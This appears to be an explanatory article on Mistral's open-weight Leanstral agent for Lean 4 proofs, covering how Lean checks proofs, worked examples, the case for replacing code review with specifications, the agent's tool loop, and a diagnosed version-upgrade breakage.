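# Leanstral: Mistral's open-weight agent for writing Lean 4 proofs

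## What is Leanstral, and what is Lean?

Leanstral is a language model from the French company Mistral AI that writes proofs a computer can check. It works in Lean 4, a programming language for stating and proving theorems, including claims about what a program does. Mistral released it on 16 March 2026 and described it in the launch post as the first open-source code agent designed for Lean 4. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It edits a file, runs a command, reads the output and continues from there.

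Mistral published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to run, change and sell what they download. For people who would rather not host a model of this size, the company added a Lean mode to Mistral Vibe, a command-line coding tool it had launched in December 2025. It also opened an API endpoint, an address to which other programs can send requests, and promised to keep it free or nearly free for a limited period while it gathered feedback and usage data for later models. Writing the same day, the programmer Simon Willison called Leanstral "open weight", where Mistral had written "open-source" (Willison, 2026). His term is safer because it covers only the weights, not the data or code behind them.

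The free endpoint offered Leanstral as a "Labs" model, which Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* classes as experimental. Mistral may change these models without notice, advises against using them in production, and gives users no way to opt out of data collection. The downloadable weights therefore matter more than the endpoint to a firm that wants proofs about private code.

The date coincided with GTC, the chipmaker NVIDIA's conference. According to live coverage by NVIDIA (2026), the opening keynote was in San Jose on 16 March, and a press release NVIDIA issued from the conference that day names Mistral as an inaugural member of the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies developing open models together. It is less certain whether Mistral also presented Leanstral at GTC. A newsletter, AI Central's *Own Your Intelligence*, counts it among four announcements Mistral made there, but the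 firmer sources establish only the shared date. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* covers the same releases and connects only the coalition with the conference.

### Two versions in six months

Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a successor, Leanstral 1.5, on 30 June 2026, and the company retired the March version from its servers the same day. The public announcement, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), followed on 2 July, so some pages give that as the new version's date and others give 30 June. Leanstral 1.5 kept the Apache licence and the free endpoint. Mistral's documentation describes it as a model for theorem proving and for autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics or requirements into formal statements and proofs.

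That endpoint was short-lived too. Mistral set its retirement for 30 September 2026, three months after opening it, and the changelog lists no new Lean model in its entries up to 22 October. Under the company's policy, requests to a retired model fail. People can still use the downloaded weights, because the licence does not lapse when a server shuts down. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, the model's page on the download site Hugging Face, explains how to run it with vLLM, a program for serving language models on one's own machines. The page also advises people to use Mistral's API if the model performs worse locally, but that option ended when the endpoint was retired.

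Mistral's pages list the model at 119 or 120 billion parameters, with 6 or 6.5 billion active, depending on rounding. For each token (a word or a piece of one), Leanstral uses only the active parameters, about a twentieth of the total, but a machine running it still has to store them all. Mistral AI's *Leanstral*, a page of the company's legal documentation, lists the base model as Mistral Small 4, a general-purpose model that Mistral released on the same day as Leanstral in March.

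### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Lean is both a functional programming language and a proof assistant. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that it is the most popular such language among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013, after creating Z3, a program that solves logical formulas automatically. Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of software bugs but, according to a June 2026 talk from the Lean project, it worked poorly for proofs about whole programs, because a small change to the code could break a proof that had previously worked. De Moura wanted a system that combined automatic proving with interactive proving, in which a person guides the proof. A non-profit organisation with 20 engineers now develops Lean.

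One language can serve both purposes because of an idea logicians call propositions as types. In most programming languages, every value has a type. The value 7 is a number, "hello" is a piece of text, and a compiler can reject a program that tries to divide one by the other. Lean extends this system to statements. Each statement is a type, and its proofs are the values of that type, which Lean users call terms. Proving a statement means constructing a term of that type.

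In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. A proof that every natural number has some property is also a function, which takes a number and returns a proof that the number has the property. A false statement is a type with no terms, so it has no proof.

Checking a proof is then the same as checking a type, which is mechanical. Lean's kernel does this check. It uses fixed rules to work out the type of the finished term, then compares that type with the statement. If they match, the theorem is proved. The result doesn't depend on how elegant the proof is, or on who or what wrote it.

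Most people write long proofs with tactics instead of raw terms. Tactics are commands that each carry out a step, such as rewriting an expression or splitting a problem into cases. After each tactic, Lean shows the remaining goals, and the proof is complete when none are left. The Lean talk compares tactics to moves in a game, and this comparison explains much of Lean's appeal to AI developers, because a model can try a tactic, get the new goals immediately, and backtrack if the tactic doesn't help. The tactics build a term that the kernel checks, so a tactic can be complicated or even contain mistakes without endangering the result.

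The trust therefore rests on a small program, which can still have bugs. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a flaw that could let a false theorem through. As one defence, programmers have written several independent kernels, some in the language Rust and one in Lean itself. A public site runs them, and a disagreement between two can expose an error in either.

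### A small example

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the larger of two natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0. The following lines define the function and then prove a property of it.

```lean
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem left_le_larger (a b : Nat) : a ≤ larger a b := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The definition is ordinary code that can be run. The line beginning with `theorem` states that, for any numbers `a` and `b`, `a` is at most `larger a b`. The word `by` marks the start of the tactics.

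`unfold larger` replaces the function's name with its definition, and the goal becomes `a ≤ if a ≤ b then b else a`. `split` then creates a case for each branch of the `if`. In the first case, the goal is `a ≤ b`, which is already an assumption. In the second, the goal is `a ≤ a`. The tactic `omega` handles simple arithmetic on whole numbers, and the symbol `<;>` applies it to both cases. No goals remain, the kernel accepts the term, and Lean reports no error. The theorem is now proved for every pair of natural numbers, whereas a test suite would have checked only some of them.

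Now let the programmer claim slightly too much, with "less than" in place of "at most".

```lean
theorem left_lt_larger (a b : Nat) : a < larger a b := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

Neither case can be proved. In the first, Lean would have to derive `a < b` from `a ≤ b`, which fails when the numbers are equal. In the second, it would have to show `a < a`. Lean marks the proof with an error reporting that `omega` could not prove the goal and listing the constraints that a counterexample might satisfy.

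The error is easy to over-read. It means that this proof failed, and a true theorem with a clumsy proof produces the same kind of message. To learn whether the statement is actually false, the programmer can test a specific case:

```lean
example : 3 < larger 3 3 := by decide
```

The tactic `decide` computes the answer where a computation can settle the matter. Here Lean's error is more informative, since it reports that `decide` proved the proposition false. The programmer can turn that single case into a theorem of its own, which establishes once and for all that the general claim was wrong:

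```lean
theorem not_always : ¬ ∀ a b : Nat, a < larger a b := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 3 3) (by decide)
```

In words, the proof assumes that the claim holds for all numbers, applies it to 3 and 3, and reaches a contradiction. Some tools built on Lean search for counterexamples automatically. For example, yamafaktory's *Formal*, a property checker that uses Lean 4, returns "refuted" for the false claim that every list of numbers equals its reverse, and gives the counterexample `[0, 1]`, whose reverse is `[1, 0]`.

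Lean users can write `sorry` in place of a proof they want to leave for later. Lean then compiles the file with a warning and lets later proofs use the theorem. This is handy for sketching a long argument from the top down, but it also means that a file can compile while its central claim has no proof. A finished proof must not depend on `sorry` anywhere, including in the lemmas it uses.

### From theorems to programs

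Most real proofs in Lean draw on Mathlib, the community's library of formalised mathematics. According to the Lean talk, it contains more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors. Taylor gives Mathlib as his main reason for using Lean. If a proof needs a standard fact about prime numbers or continuous functions, someone has probably already proved it in a form the kernel accepts.

The library has also shown that the method works on mathematics that experts were unsure about, where people could not rely on their own reading of a proof. In an early case in 2020, Fields Medallist Peter Scholze asked the community to formalise a theorem of his whose proof had left him with "some small lingering doubts". A team under Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections. According to the Lean talk, the team also simplified the argument, and did all this without fully understanding the proof.

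They did have to understand the statement, however, because the kernel checks that a proof matches its statement but can't check that the statement expresses what its author meant. The Xena post gives the example of a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It lets `a`, `b`, `c` and `n` be any natural numbers, requires only that `n` be at least 3, and states that the `n`th powers of `a` and `b` never add up to the `n`th power of `c`.

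Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and setting `a`, `b` and `c` to 0 gives 0 + 0 = 0. No proof of it can compile, so the mistake would be noticed in this case. If a statement didn't express the intended theorem but was still provable, its proof would compile and the mistake could go unnoticed.

For a program, the statement to be proved is the specification, a formal account of what the program must do. The theorem about `larger` is part of one. A fuller specification would also require the result to be at least `b` and to equal either `a` or `b`. The last condition rules out a function that returns `a + b`, which would also satisfy the inequalities. Formal verification means giving a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification.

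The Lean talk gives an example of this in software that people use. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, from C into Lean. The converted code passed zlib's test suite, and the AI then proved that compressing any data and decompressing the result gives back exactly the original, at any compression level and with any output limit large enough to hold the data. This statement takes a few seconds to read and covers inputs that no test has tried. Anyone relying on the proof has to notice that it doesn't cover how fast the code runs or whether compression makes the data smaller.

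Proofs about software also need upkeep. When code changes, definitions change with it, and a new release of Lean can stop an old proof from compiling. Proof engineering is the work of writing and maintaining proofs inside a large repository. It includes choosing definitions that later proofs can use, filling gaps that colleagues have left, and repairing whatever the latest change has broken. A competition problem, by comparison, is a single self-contained statement that doesn't change once solved. Mistral built Leanstral for proof engineering and tested the March version on changes to a real project to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

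The commercial motive has less to do with mathematics than with vibe-coding, which means building software by telling an AI what one wants and accepting the code it returns without reading it closely. This is quick, but nobody can vouch for the code. Mistral's launch post proposes agents that write the program and also prove that it meets a strict specification, so that "humans dictate what they want" and no longer debug what the machine wrote. People would then read specifications instead of code. That wouldn't save any reading for `larger`, because the function is shorter than any complete description of it, but for zlib people would read one sentence instead of a whole compression library.

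## Why replace human review of AI-written code with proofs?

The case that Mistral AI makes for reading specifications instead of code needs four premises:

1. AI writes code faster than experts can review it.
2. A statement of what the code should do is shorter than the code.
3. A model can find a proof that the code matches the statement.
4. The program that checks the proof is trustworthy.

If all four hold, a person need only read the statement.

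Whether models can prove things about real code and how far to trust Lean's checker are technical questions. The claim that reviewers are overloaded is about workplaces, and many researchers tested it in 2025 and 2026. Mistral also assumes, without saying so, that people review code only to find out whether it does what it should. If they also have other reasons, a proof doesn't do that part of the work, however good the model and the checker are.

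### Can reviewers keep up?

Most teams review code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues read and discuss before someone merges them into the shared code. Agents opened 17 million pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in March 2026, according to an interview with its chief operating officer on the podcast AI & I. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) gives a similar monthly figure but dates it to June. *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (AI World, 2026) reports that in a set of 1 million open-source repositories, the share of pull requests naming an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. That count excludes any agent whose user didn't credit it.

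More code doesn't necessarily overload reviewers, so review times are better evidence of overload than the amount of code. The biggest data set is in Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, which draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers. Faros, which sells analytics about software teams, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the median wait before anyone started reviewing rose by 156.6%. Pull requests also got 51.3% larger, and teams merged 31.3% more of them without review by a human or a machine.

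The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. A team's high AI use will mostly be in recent quarters, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changed over two years. Faros also reported only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which leaves out those that changed little with AI use.

Studies with control groups find smaller effects. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studies the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that at first supported only some programming languages. It compares Microsoft-owned open-source projects in supported languages with those in other languages, before and after the launch. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits (saved changes) of their own, while some of the least active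 contributors made 43.5% more. The result is dated, because Copilot then suggested code to a person at the keyboard, while agents today submit whole changes. But it is the pattern Mistral worries about, in which many people produce code with little effort and a few experts have to read it.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used a similar design to study projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. These projects added 28.6% more lines on average, but the gain in speed was significant only in the first two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30.3% and code complexity rose by 41.6%, and both stayed high.

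Inside companies, the review load seems to rise fairly directly with output. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a mid-sized firm whose management ordered developers to double their output with AI. The review load grew in step, and AI reviewers largely replaced the human ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers for 28 months through a similar mandate, until AI tools were writing most of their code, and reached the conclusion stated in its title. A developer quoted in *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's software delivery research group DORA, reports writing less code but spending "more time babysitting the AI".

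It is much less clear whether people have responded by giving up on review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at about 33,600 pull requests written by agents and found that 84% had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents, though some of those may have had a human reader who left no comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that among agent-written pull requests that projects merged, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who had looked at an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they don't.

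The evidence on defects is mixed as well. Faros found 28.7% more bugs per pull request, but the pull requests had also grown by half, and Faros has yet to separate the two effects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that projects reverted commits by Anthropic's Claude Code 32% less often than human ones, and commits by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. The evidence that AI gives reviewers more to read is good, but the evidence that the code is worse is much weaker. Mistral's argument depends only on the extra reading, because even if agents make no more mistakes than colleagues do, someone has to find those mistakes without knowing beforehand where they are.

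Proofs are only one possible response to overloaded reviewers, though. Treude and Baltes went through 50 policies, essays and product announcements from October 2025 to October 2026. The most common complaint, found in 35 of them, was about review capacity. Projects most often responded by restricting who may submit changes. Ladybird, a web browser project, now takes code only from its own maintainers. StrongDM, a company that makes security software, is at the other extreme. Three of its engineers published a manifesto for a "Software Factory" in February 2026. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes it as a system in which no human writes or reviews code. People design specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores. Mistral proposes nearly the same division of labour, with proofs in place of tests.

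### What else do reviewers do?

In a 2013 study of code review by Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird, developers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, and passing on knowledge was an added benefit. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used that study's nine types of comment to sort 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. A language model did the sorting, and its labels agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 383.

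More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements to the code. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked why the author had done something, discussed the tests and explained the project's practices. Human reviewers' conversations about AI-written code had 11.8% more rounds than their conversations about human-written code.

Proofs could take over part of the search for defects, including some security flaws. Once a program is proved to behave a certain way on every input, nobody has to trace through the code to check that behaviour. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, imagines an AI rewriting an encryption library whose running time must not depend on the secret key, because an attacker could otherwise learn about the key by timing the library. Tests and careful reviewers can both miss a single branch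 that depends on the key, while an attempt to prove that the running time is independent of the key would fail. But someone must first think of the timing attack and ask for that proof.

De Moura also points out that human review can miss serious bugs. Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL library that exposed the private communications of millions of people, went undetected through two years of code review.

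A proof of correctness doesn't show that code is well designed or easy to maintain. A good reviewer would reject the example function `larger`, even with a proof, because Lean's existing `max` function does the same job. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one finding that AI agents often missed chances to reuse existing code in one Python repository, and another that when Claude Code's pull requests needed revision, it was often to meet the project's own standards.

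Proofs would also do little to spread knowledge through a team. A colleague who has read only the specification knows what the code does, which is enough to use it but not to change it. Agarwal and colleagues report that some practitioners worry about "cognitive debt", the understanding that developers fail to build when they stop reading code closely. This may matter less if an agent makes the next change and proves the result again, but the team then relies on the agent for every later repair.

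Reviewers also decide whether a change should be made at all. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an older study of contributors whose pull requests had been rejected. Common reasons were that the work duplicated something or didn't fit the project's direction, and a proof of correctness would not have fixed either problem.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and distinguish a correct change from a reviewable one. Respondents wanted a change of limited scope, with an explanation of why the project needs it, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who will maintain the code after it is merged. A machine-checked proof would be unusually good evidence, but it wouldn't explain why the project needs the change or provide someone to contact when the system breaks.

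This leaves a claim that is smaller than Mistral's but still useful. Reviewers interviewed for *Level Up!* thought that better tools and workflows could free them to focus on important, high-level concerns. Proofs might do that by taking over much of the line-by-line checking of behaviour, though people would still have to read more than the theorem.

### Can people write down what they want?

De Moura, who created Lean and so has a stake in the answer, makes the fullest case that they can, at least well enough. He expects specification to become the core of engineering as AI takes over the implementation. He concedes that specifications aren't always easy to write, but argues that they are easier to write than the optimised code. As a shortcut, he suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. The user and the AI write the simple version together,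 then the AI writes the efficient version and proves that the two always give the same results.

A toy case in Lean is adding up the numbers from 1 to `n`:

```lean
def slowSum : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => (n + 1) + slowSum n

def fastSum (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  n * (n + 1) / 2
```

`slowSum` follows the description literally, adding one number at a time, while `fastSum` uses a formula that a reader may not recognise. A proof that `fastSum n = slowSum n` for every `n` lets anyone who trusts `slowSum` use `fastSum` without checking the formula.

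The specification in this example is longer than the code, but it is easier to believe. So Mistral's premise about brevity is not quite right, and the argument works better if it requires only that people can judge the specification more easily than the program.

Even a short statement takes some care to judge. De Moura's essay prints an early version of the theorem about the compression library zlib, which covers only data smaller than 1,024 megabytes. No customer had asked for this limit; the AI, working with little guidance, had picked one that was enough to complete the proof. The version in the later Lean talk has no such fixed limit, but a user of the first version had to notice the condition and decide whether it mattered. Zlib is also an easy case, as de Moura says, because its algorithm is simpler than a database engine and a clear public document already describes its format.

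Most software starts with no such document, and often the customer doesn't yet know what to ask for. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* that clients cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly before they have built and tried some versions of it. A commenter called vidarh raised the same objection in the Hacker News discussion of Mistral AI's launch post, writing that locking everything down at the start is "often impossible and/or inadvisable" and that people would often be happier with a specification at the end, once they have seen what they like. On this view, a specification records decisions people made by trying things out, and someone still has to look at the early versions.

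Mistral has partly moved away from having humans specify what they want. In a search for bugs that Mistral AI described in July 2026, Leanstral 1.5 read existing code, inferred what its programmers had intended and wrote the properties to prove. Most of the violations it flagged were not genuine bugs. Inferring intentions allows checks on code that has no specification, but it removes the step in which a person says what the program is for. De Moura wants people to keep that step. A specification for a voting system or a medical device contains value judgements, he writes, and making it formal and public lets others examine those judgements, though it doesn't settle who should make them.

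The best reply to Brooks and vidarh is that a team doesn't have to specify everything. It can prove the few properties it is sure about and review the rest as before. Another commenter in the same discussion, baq, described hunting a bug that several leading AI models had failed to find in a cache, a store of saved results. He had a model translate the code into TLA+, a language for describing and checking how systems behave. The translation took about five minutes, and the check found the bug in seconds. This is one anecdote, and TLA+ is not Lean, but he found the bug without specifying the whole program.

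Teams can also write a partial specification for the code where it will save the most reading. The Lean talk describes a Google project for "unsafe" Rust, the parts of a program where the programmer switches off some of Rust's safety checks. According to the talk, such code accounts for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software. Developers previously described the conditions for safe use only in prose. In this project, they write them in comments beside the code, in a form that Lean can check.

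Mistral's launch post contains a partial specification too. Leanstral proved a theorem about `plus2`, a one-line program in a small teaching language that adds 2 to a variable `X`. The theorem is that if `X` starts at `n` and the program finishes, `X` ends at `n + 2`. A reviewer who has the proof doesn't need to check the arithmetic. But the theorem would also hold for a program that added 2 to `X` but wiped every other variable, or for one that never finished. The reviewer still has to rule those out by reading the code or asking for a stronger theorem.

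## How does Leanstral work through a proof task?

Leanstral proposes each action, and a program on the user's computer, Mistral Vibe, carries it out. Vibe can read and write the user's files, run shell commands and call other tools, according to Mistral AI's *Vibe Code*. Developers call this kind of program a scaffold. Leanstral needs one because a language model only takes in and produces text, so it can't open a file or run Lean by itself.

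The user starts Vibe inside a Lean project with the command `vibe --agent lean` and types a request in ordinary language. By default, Vibe asks permission before running shell commands but edits files without asking. The `--yolo` option approves the model's changes automatically. In its model card, Mistral AI says that some tasks take hours, which makes this option tempting, but it also tells users to be careful with it.

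### One task from prompt to finished file

Suppose a project contains the two functions from the earlier example, `slowSum` and its shortcut `fastSum`. A colleague has stated that they always agree and left the proof for later:

```lean
theorem fast_eq_slow (n : Nat) : fastSum n = slowSum n := by
  sorry
```

The user asks Leanstral to finish the proof. The session below is invented, but it uses the methods Mistral AI describes: editing files, running commands, inspecting goals and errors, and building extra lemmas.

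The agent first reads the file, the two definitions and the list of imports, and learns from the imports that Mathlib is available. It then tries induction, which means proving the claim for 0 and showing that if it holds for `n`, it also holds for `n + 1`.

```lean
theorem fast_eq_slow (n : Nat) : fastSum n = slowSum n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [fastSum, slowSum]
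    omega
```

Lean accepts the case for 0 but reports that `omega` failed on the last line. The agent asks for the goal at that point:

```
n : Nat
ih : fastSum n = slowSum n
⊢ (n + 1) * (n + 1 + 1) / 2 = n + 1 + slowSum n
```

The symbol `⊢` marks the statement left to prove, and the proof may use the lines above it. The `omega` tactic failed because the goal multiplies two expressions containing `n`, and `omega` can only multiply a variable by a fixed number. The division by 2 is also awkward because division of natural numbers rounds down.

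The agent can avoid the division by first proving a fact about twice the sum. It searches Mathlib in case someone has already done this. Mathlib does have the formula, but for its own notation for sums, which `slowSum` doesn't use. The agent therefore writes a helper lemma and builds the theorem on it:

```lean
theorem two_mul_slowSum (n : Nat) : 2 * slowSum n = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
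  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [slowSum, Nat.mul_add, ih]
    ring

theorem fast_eq_slow (n : Nat) : fastSum n = slowSum n := by
  rw [fastSum, ← two_mul_slowSum]
  omega
```

In the lemma, `rw` expands one step of `slowSum`, multiplies out the bracket and substitutes the induction hypothesis `ih`. Mathlib's `ring` tactic then confirms that the two sides are the same polynomial. In the theorem, `rw` replaces `n * (n + 1)` with `2 * slowSum n`. The remaining goal is to show that half of twice a number is the number, which `omega` can do. The agent compiles the file again, finds no errors and no `sorry`, and reports to the user.

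A sample reply in the model card shows what can happen without the loop. The model had no tools to check its answer to a question about modelling state machines. The reply defines a counter whose only move is from `n` to `n + 1`, then states that a single move leads from 0 to every positive number and describes the proof as trivial. The statement is false, since no single move leads from 0 to 2. Lean would have rejected any attempted proof, and the agent could then have corrected the statement.

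### Goals, errors and searches on request

People who write Lean in an editor see errors and remaining goals as they type, supplied by a language server that keeps analysing the file in the background. Oliver Dressler's lean-lsp-mcp gives AI agents access to the same information. Mistral AI says in its launch post that it trained Leanstral specifically to work well with lean-lsp-mcp. Users have to add the tool to Vibe themselves, with a few lines in a settings file.

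The "mcp" in lean-lsp-mcp stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. An MCP server provides a list of tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each, and the scaffold shows this list to the model. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The scaffold passes the request to the server, which returns the result as text. Any scaffold that supports the protocol can use the same server, so lean-lsp-mcp also works with Claude Code and Cursor.

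The *lean-lsp-mcp* page on PyPI, Python's public package index, documents about twenty tools. `lean_goal` returns the goal before and after the tactic on a given line, so the agent can see what the tactic changed. This is the most important tool and should be used often, according to the description that models receive, which is reproduced on Glama, a directory of such servers. `lean_diagnostic_messages` lists the errors and warnings in a file with their positions. A typical message is that `simp`, a tactic that simplifies expressions, "made no progress".

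`lean_multi_attempt` tries several tactics at one point in a proof without changing the file, and returns the resulting goal and any errors for each. In the documentation's example, the first tactic uses a theorem called `Nat.pow_sub`, and Lean returns an error because it can't find that name. The second starts a proof by contradiction, which works and produces a new goal. The agent gets both results from one request and can then edit the file once. Reservoir, Lean's package directory, lists a newer tool called Lean Beam, which is built on the same idea and can run many such trials at the same time inside the real file.

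Language models often invent plausible names for theorems and definitions, and several search tools help prevent this. `lean_local_search` checks whether a definition or theorem exists in the project or in Lean's standard library. For Mathlib, LeanSearch takes a description in English, such as "Cauchy Schwarz", while Loogle takes a pattern, such as a product in which one factor is a power. Another tool looks for theorems that might apply to the current goal. Most of these searches run on free public websites that allow three requests every 30 seconds, so an agent can't search before every step.

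### Which tools help most?

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each kind of tool separately. The researchers gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the task of translating 400 graduate-level theorem statements from English into Lean. They tested all eight combinations of three tools, including no tools: feedback from Lean's compiler, a search for definitions, and first drafts from a smaller model trained for this kind of translation. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and a language model judged that it meant the same as the original.

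On average, compiler feedback raised the share of faithful translations by 32.3 percentage points, and search raised it by 6.8. The specialist's drafts raised it by an average of 0.9 points, which could be chance. With no tools, 19.75% of translations were faithful. Feedback alone raised this to 61.25%, and feedback and search together raised it to 62%. Search helped more when the agent had no feedback, probably because an agent with feedback can already learn from compiler errors that a name doesn't exist.

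This supports the emphasis on goals and errors in Leanstral's design, but the agent in this experiment had to write only statements, without proofs. A prover also has to find the lemmas its argument needs, and error messages rarely identify them, so search may help Leanstral more than it helped that agent.

With feedback alone, 91.5% of the translations compiled, but about 30% of the total were valid Lean that didn't meet the standard for faithfulness. The loop can't correct these mistakes because they produce no errors for the agent to fix.

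Other researchers have also used lean-lsp-mcp for proofs. In *FLARE*, Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026) gave it to an agent that proves whether one version of an optimisation problem can safely replace another. The agent found five invalid shortcuts that an earlier AI system had proposed, all of which had passed tests on particular cases. This is evidence that the method works outside Mistral, but not that this set of tools is the best one.

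### When the context fills up

Everything the agent reads and writes during a session goes into its context, the text the model can consider at once. Leanstral's context holds up to 256,000 tokens, but in the model card Mistral recommends staying below 200,000. A long Lean session can easily exceed this, because each attempt adds code, error messages and goals.

Vibe handles this by compaction. When the context reaches a set size, Vibe replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, and the agent continues from there. Mistral's suggested settings for people running Leanstral 1.5 themselves trigger compaction at 168,000 tokens. In Mistral's longest published example, a proof about the running time of operations on a search tree, the model used more than 2.7 million tokens and 22 compactions, about one every 120,000 tokens.

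Compaction works better for proofs than for many other long tasks because finished lemmas are saved in files, and the agent can run Lean to see which parts still have errors instead of relying on the summary. The files are less likely to show why an approach failed. If the summary leaves that out too, the agent may spend another hour on the same approach.

Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, used a team of agents to formalise a theorem from quantum physics. They faced the same limit and found that one session couldn't reliably hold the source papers, the existing library, the state of the proof and the intended theorem together. They therefore split the project into small tasks and gave the agents a lasting memory of corrected conventions and rejected approaches. A 150-page plan linked each mathematical statement to its Lean code. The resulting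 library has about 227,000 lines and cost $20,206 in recorded model fees. Leanstral's compaction is much simpler to set up, but Mistral hasn't published any measurement of how much it loses.

### A proof that broke in a new release

In the launch post, Mistral gave the March version a question from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. A script had stopped compiling in Lean 4.29.0-rc6, a test version too recent for Leanstral's training data. The script contained a type alias, a second name for an existing type:

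```lean
def T2 := List Bool
```

The tactic `rw` stopped matching the pattern `(L2 n).length` in a proof that used an alias for `List Bool`, the type of lists of true-or-false values. Leanstral wrote test code that reproduced the failure, traced the problem to the alias, and suggested replacing `def` with `abbrev` in its definition. The proof worked again after that change.

One word made the difference because of how `rw` works. Given an equation, `rw` looks in the goal for the equation's left side and replaces it with the right side. To do this, it must check whether a piece of the goal is the same as the left side, and Lean has more than one standard for what counts as the same.

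The broadest one that matters here is definitional equality. Two expressions are definitionally equal if Lean can turn them into the same thing by computing and by replacing names with their definitions. `2 + 2` and `4` are definitionally equal, and so are `T2` and `List Bool`. Replacing every name can be very slow, so each tactic has a transparency level that limits which definitions it may unfold. According to *Definitions* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, `abbrev` differs from `def` only in marking the new name as reducible. Even tactics that unfold few definitions, such as `rw`, may unfold reducible names.

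By that rule, the script should never have worked. Loreaux (2024), in *reducible defeq and rewrites*, a thread on Lean's discussion forum, had noticed the same puzzle two years earlier, when `rw` treated an alias he had written with `def` as interchangeable with its definition. This happened because of implicit arguments, which are inputs that Lean fills in itself and normally doesn't display. The function `length` has one, the type of the list's elements. Older versions of Lean compared implicit arguments less strictly than the rest of the expression. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0 (2026-03-27)* (2026) announced the end of this exception, which had made Lean's speed unpredictable and had hidden mistakes in libraries.

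Mistral's post doesn't print the whole script, but this change probably caused the failure. A shorter script shows how it can happen:

```lean
def T2 := List Bool

example (xs : List T2) (n : Nat)
    (h : @List.length (List Bool) xs = n) :
    @List.length T2 xs = n := by
  rw [h]
```

The `@` shows the implicit element type, which is `List Bool` in `h` and `T2` in the goal. Since version 4.29, `rw` doesn't unfold `T2` to compare them, so it finds no match. It does unfold `T2` if the definition is `abbrev T2 := List Bool`. The tactic `exact h` would finish the proof even with `def`, because it unfolds ordinary definitions. Mistral's explanation is therefore slightly wrong to say that `abbrev` makes the two types definitionally equal. They are definitionally equal with `def` too, and `abbrev` only lets `rw` use that equality.

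Without the `@`, Lean would display both expressions as `xs.length`, and the user would get an error about a missing pattern that is visible on the screen. IntGrah (2026), in *Simp and rw regressions in 4.29.0-rc2*, complained of this in February 2026 after updating some code, and another user explained the cause 14 minutes later. An experienced Lean user could therefore have made Leanstral's diagnosis, but many people who run into this error don't have one to ask. Mistral chose the example, and one success doesn't show how often Leanstral fails at such repairs.

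Changing `def` to `abbrev` also isn't right for every alias, because it removes a separation that some programmers want. They use `def` deliberately to keep Lean's automation from treating the new type like the old one, for example because they may want to give `T2` its own ordering. The release notes describe a narrower attribute, which allows unfolding mainly in implicit arguments, and an option that restores the old behaviour for a single declaration.

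Breakages of this kind have continued. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) describes another tightening of transparency as the change in that release most likely to need attention. Because a model's training data will always be older than the newest Lean, the test code Leanstral wrote was more useful than anything it had learned about `rw` in training.

### Translating a small language from Rocq

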